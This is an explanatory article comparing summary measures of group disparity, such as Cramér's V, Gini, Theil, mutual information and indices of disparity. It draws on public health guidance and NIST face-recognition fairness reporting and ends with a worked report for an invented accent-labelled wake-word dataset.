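Public health researchers call this the index of disparity, but they don't all use the same reference, so a reader can't tell from the name alone what someone has calculated. *How to measure health disparities*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses the overall rate, while *A Summary Measure of Health Inequalities for a Pay-for-Population Health Performance System* describes the index as comparing the healthiest group with all the others.

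The between-group variance squares the distances and weights them by group size, Σp(r − μ)², which gives more influence to groups far from the overall rate. Its square root, s, is in the same units as the label rates. Cramér's V is closely related. Its general formula is

V = √(χ² / (n × min(K − 1, C − 1)))

where n is the number of examples, C is the number of possible labels, and χ² adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over every combination of group and label. With two labels, it simplifies to

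V = s / √(μ(1 − μ))

The denominator is the largest value s could have at that overall rate, reached when each group's labels are all positive or all negative. V is therefore the spread between groups as a fraction of its maximum. For A, V is 0.12/0.498 = 0.24.

Economists developed the Gini coefficient to study incomes. It averages the differences between all pairs of groups, so that every group counts equally, and divides by twice the average rate. The Theil index, Σp(r/μ)ln(r/μ), also comes from that field and is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information, which Žliobaitė includes among the possible measures of discrimination, is the amount by which knowing someone's group reduces uncertainty about their label:

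I = H(μ) − Σp H(r), where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

Dividing the mutual information between the labels and the groups by the square root of the product of their entropies puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last column of the next table repeats A with only 20 people in the low group and 1,000 in each of the others:

| Measure | A | B | C | A, small low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pairwise ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
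| Average shortfall from the highest | 12.5% | 50% | 31% | 12.5% |
| Index of disparity, from the overall rate | 18% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| The same, weighted by group size | 18% | 27% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Gini coefficient, unweighted | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Between-group standard deviation (s) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Cramér's V | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Theil index | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
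| Normalised mutual information | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.001 |

V is nearly the same for all three datasets. One group far below the others produces the same variance as one group far above them, so V differs between A and B only because their overall rates differ. Mutual information has the same weakness. The average shortfall distinguishes the datasets best, because it is proportional to the number of extra positive labels needed to bring every group up to the highest rate (300, 1,200 and 750 for the three datasets).

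V has the advantage of working for any number of groups and labels. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it also doesn't depend on which label counts as positive. The Gini coefficient is higher in B than in A for positive labels, but for negative labels it is 0.09 in B and 0.13 in A, so the ranking reverses. V also has some experimental support, since it tracked the bias of the facial expression models far better than measures of group size did.

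### Small groups in a weighted measure

In the last column of the table, the low group still has half the label rate of everyone else, but V has fallen to 0.04. Five groups of equal size, four with a label rate of 0.60 and one with a rate of 0.55, would also have a V of 0.04. A reader who saw only V could not distinguish a severe disadvantage for 20 people from a slight one for 1,000. The maximum pairwise ratio does distinguish them (2 against 1.09), but it cannot distinguish A from B, because it uses only two groups.

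A significance test across all groups can have the same problem. For A with the small group, a chi-squared test across the five groups gives a χ² of 7.45 and a p-value of 0.11, which most analysts would not treat as evidence of a difference. Comparing the 20 people with everyone else gives the same χ² but a p-value of 0.006, or 0.03 after multiplying by five to allow for testing each group in turn. The p-value is lower because this comparison has one degree of freedom instead of four. The overall test's other three degrees of freedom are for differences among the four large groups, which do not differ.

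Whether to weight by size is partly an ethical question, as the CDC guide notes. A weighted measure suits a developer who wants to know how much of the data a disparity affects, while an unweighted one treats each group as equally important. Reporting both takes little extra work. In the table, the two versions of the index of disparity are the same when the groups are equal in size and differ by a factor of 20 when they are not. A large difference between them therefore suggests that a small group is far from the overall rate.

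### Measures of group size

None of these measures shows whether a dataset has enough examples from each group. To check that, a developer needs a measure that ignores the labels, such as the effective number of groups defined earlier. This number is 5 for each of datasets A, B and C, and 4.1 for the version of A with the small group.

In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also use the Shannon evenness index, which divides the entropy of the group shares by the largest value possible for the number of groups present. Evenness is 0.88 for A with the small group. If the developer deletes those 20 people, it rises to 1, the best possible score, because the four remaining groups are equal in size and the missing group no longer counts. The effective number correctly falls, from 4.1 to 4. Anyone who reports evenness should also say how many groups are missing.

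Another of their measures compares the dataset with an ideal one in which every group has the same share. It adds up the absolute differences in share and halves the total. For dataset A with the small group, the result is 0.195, so 19.5% of the examples would have to come from a different group for the groups to be equal in size. This measure is easier to explain to a non-specialist than entropy.

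### Public health

Health researchers have compared such measures for decades, usually to describe differences in disease or access to care. In a methods report for the US National Center for Health Statistics, Keppel and colleagues define a disparity as the quantity that separates a group from a specified reference point. A disparity therefore can't be measured until someone chooses a reference point, and they call that choice a critical issue.

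The CDC guide states that there is no gold standard and that different measures can give different sizes and directions for the same disparity. Citing Keppel's report among others, it recommends measuring disparities in absolute and relative terms, which here would mean reporting a difference as well as a ratio.

The guide illustrates its measures with HIV cases among seven racial and ethnic groups. The highest rate is 13.9 per 100,000, among Black people, and the lowest is about 0.5, among Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, a group with 213,000 people and one case. The maximum pairwise ratio is about 30. With one more case among Pacific Islanders, white people would have the lowest rate and the ratio would be 26. With no cases, the ratio would be undefined. The Gini coefficient weighted by population is 0.65 in all three situations, since one case in 3,254 hardly affects it. The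 weighted measure is more stable here, but that is because it gives almost no weight to Pacific Islanders.

Pearcy (2003) gives a different reason to summarise all the groups. With three or more groups, some differences may grow while others shrink, in which case pairwise comparisons don't show whether overall disparity has increased. This happened in the earlier example when C's rates changed to 0.58, 0.58, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.32. The DI of the most imbalanced pair improved from 0.50 to 0.55, but V rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

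*Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, by two researchers at the World Health Organization, advises choosing a set of measures that fits the data and the purpose. It also distinguishes groups with a natural order, such as income bands, from groups without one, such as regions. For ordered groups, it describes the slope index of inequality. To calculate it, the analyst ranks everyone from 0 to 1 by group, fits a regression of the rate on rank, and subtracts the predicted value at 0 from the predicted value at 1.

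The slope index is useful for age. Suppose C's five groups are age bands and the label rate rises steadily from 0.30 in the youngest to 0.60 in the oldest. A straight-line regression gives a slope index of 0.37. If the same rates instead occur in the order 0.52, 0.45, 0.38, 0.30, 0.60, the DI is still 0.50 and V is still 0.21, but the slope index is 0.005, because the rate falls with age and then jumps in the oldest band. A low slope index therefore doesn't mean that the groups have similar rates, although a high one is evidence of a trend.

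The WHO researchers also describe impact measures, which estimate how much the overall average would improve if inequality disappeared. If every group reached the highest group's rate, the overall label rate would rise by 6 percentage points in A, 24 in B and 15 in C. For a polar outcome such as a loan, this may be the most informative single number, though using it means assuming that the highest rate is right for everybody.

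None of these sources proposes abandoning simple ratios. According to *Equity-Oriented Monitoring in the Context of Universal Health Coverage*, measures that use all the groups can account for differences in group size but may be less intuitive. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization* finds ratios better suited to a small number of groups, or to two groups that the researcher has a particular reason to compare. The usual practice in machine learning, comparing the two most extreme groups in a long list, meets neither condition.

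### Face recognition

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms and publishes both error rates by demographic group. In 2021, NIST researchers proposed summarising these rates with the Inequity Rate. It takes the maximum pairwise ratio for each type of error, raises it to a power that reflects that error's importance, and multiplies the two results.

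In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) tested this measure on NIST's results for 126 algorithms and eight demographic groups. With equal weights, it ranged from 2.4 to 26.4. They objected that it has no upper limit, which makes it hard to say what a good score is, and that it is undefined if any group has no errors. They also tested a measure based on differences, from the Swiss research institute Idiap. More than 95% of its values fell between 0.9 and 1, where 1 means perfectly fair. False match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates that even large disparities in false matches barely affected the score.

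Howard and colleagues proposed using the Gini coefficient instead, in the version shown in the table above. It runs from 0 to 1 and still works when some groups have no errors. But like the maximum pairwise ratio, it depends on how the groups are defined. In their example, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and merging the first two brings it to 0. They recommend that anyone who reports the coefficient also state the groupings and their sizes. Another drawback is that the coefficient doesn't reflect how high the error rates are. If four groups have no errors and the fifth has an error rate of 0.1%, the coefficient is 1, the same as if the fifth group's rate were 50%.

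In a 2022 draft report on summarising demographic differences, NIST found no measure perfectly suited to the task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. Its leading candidate was the highest error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates (the Kth root of the product of K rates). Suppose four groups have a false match rate of 0.1% and a fifth has 0.001%. The maximum pairwise ratio is 100, almost entirely because the software does so well on the fifth group. The highest rate divided by the geometric mean is about 2.5.

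Dividing the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates reduces the influence of one very low rate, but it can hide a widespread problem. If the rates in A were error rates, four groups would have twice the error rate of the fifth, yet the result would be 1.15, close to the ideal of 1. In B, where only one group would have twice the error rate of the others, it would be 1.74. The measure is therefore lower when most groups do badly than when only one does. It also can't be calculated when any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then 0.

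NIST has not settled on one number. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a public table last updated in March 2025, gives several measures of false matches for each algorithm:

- the lowest and highest rates among groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes
- the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, to the arithmetic mean and to the geometric mean
- the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale
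- the Gini coefficient
- ratios for named groups, such as East Africa to Eastern Europe, women to men, and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35

For the named ratios, NIST averages over the other attributes. The rate for women, for instance, is the geometric mean of 25 rates, one for each combination of region and age. Every combination counts equally, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's doesn't depend on whether the women in the test are older than the men. A dataset's developer could average label rates the same way if every combination had enough examples.

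The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), also allows a choice of summary measures. In slides on a draft, Vemury and Howard (2022) list a difference or a ratio for two groups and, for more than two, either the worst rate divided by the geometric mean or a Gini-based measure. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, report that the final standard requires differences and ratios for each group but doesn't prescribe a single summary. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows the standard in using the Gini coefficient and strongly discourages reporting only the average and standard deviation of accuracy across groups.

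A summary measure needs the underlying rates beside it, as a study by Öztürk and colleagues shows. They tested whether general AI models that accept images can verify faces. With each model's threshold set so that its two overall error rates were equal, the most accurate model had an error rate of 5.1% and a Gini coefficient of 0.092 across four ethnic groups. The least accurate had an error rate of 33.7% and a Gini coefficient of 0.059. The second model is fairer by the Gini coefficient, but only because its error rates are almost equally high for every group. At stricter thresholds, ratio-based measures often became undefined because some groups had no false matches.

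### A report for one attribute

Both fields have moved towards publishing each group's figures with one or more summaries. The next table shows both for an invented wake-up-word dataset with the five accent groups from the earlier example on minimum group sizes. Each clip comes from a different speaker, and a positive label means the clip contains the wake-up word.

| Accent | Clips | Positive | Label rate (95% interval) | Ratio to Northern (95% interval) |
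|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern (reference) | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 (0.57–0.63) | 1 |
| Southern | 400 | 220 | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.92 (0.83–1.02) |
| Western | 60 | 27 | 0.45 (0.33–0.58) | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) |
| Eastern | 30 | 9 | 0.30 (0.17–0.48) | 0.50 (0.29–0.87) |
| Island (excluded from summaries) | 8 | 1 | 0.13 (0.02–0.47) | 0.21 (0.03–1.30) |
| Not recorded (not compared) | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | – |

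The intervals for the label rates use Wilson's method, which works better for small groups than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. The notes below the table would give the choices behind it and the summaries:

- **Reference:** Northern, which has the highest label rate and is also the largest group.
- **Exclusions:** groups with fewer than 20 clips, a minimum set before anyone calculated the rates. This excludes Island.
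- **Group sizes:** the effective number of groups is 2.4 out of 5, counting Island.
- **All compared groups:** Cramér's V is 0.11, and a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.0008.
- **Most imbalanced pair:** Eastern and Northern, with a DI of 0.50 (9 of 30 clips against 600 of 1,000). The interval is 0.24 to 1.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs. Including Island would make the pair Island and Northern, with a DI of 0.21.

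The chi-squared test is strong evidence that the four rates are not all equal, but the corrected interval shows that 30 clips give only an imprecise estimate of the largest gap. The report has no pass or fail column because, according to Fairlearn's documentation, the four-fifths rule is not valid outside US federal employment law. That law does not apply to speakers' accents in a set of voice recordings.

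The table also shows that replacing nine of the Eastern speakers' negative clips with positive ones would bring their rate up to the Northern rate, which is a small job for a recording team. The Island group needs more speakers before anyone can tell whether its label rate is low.
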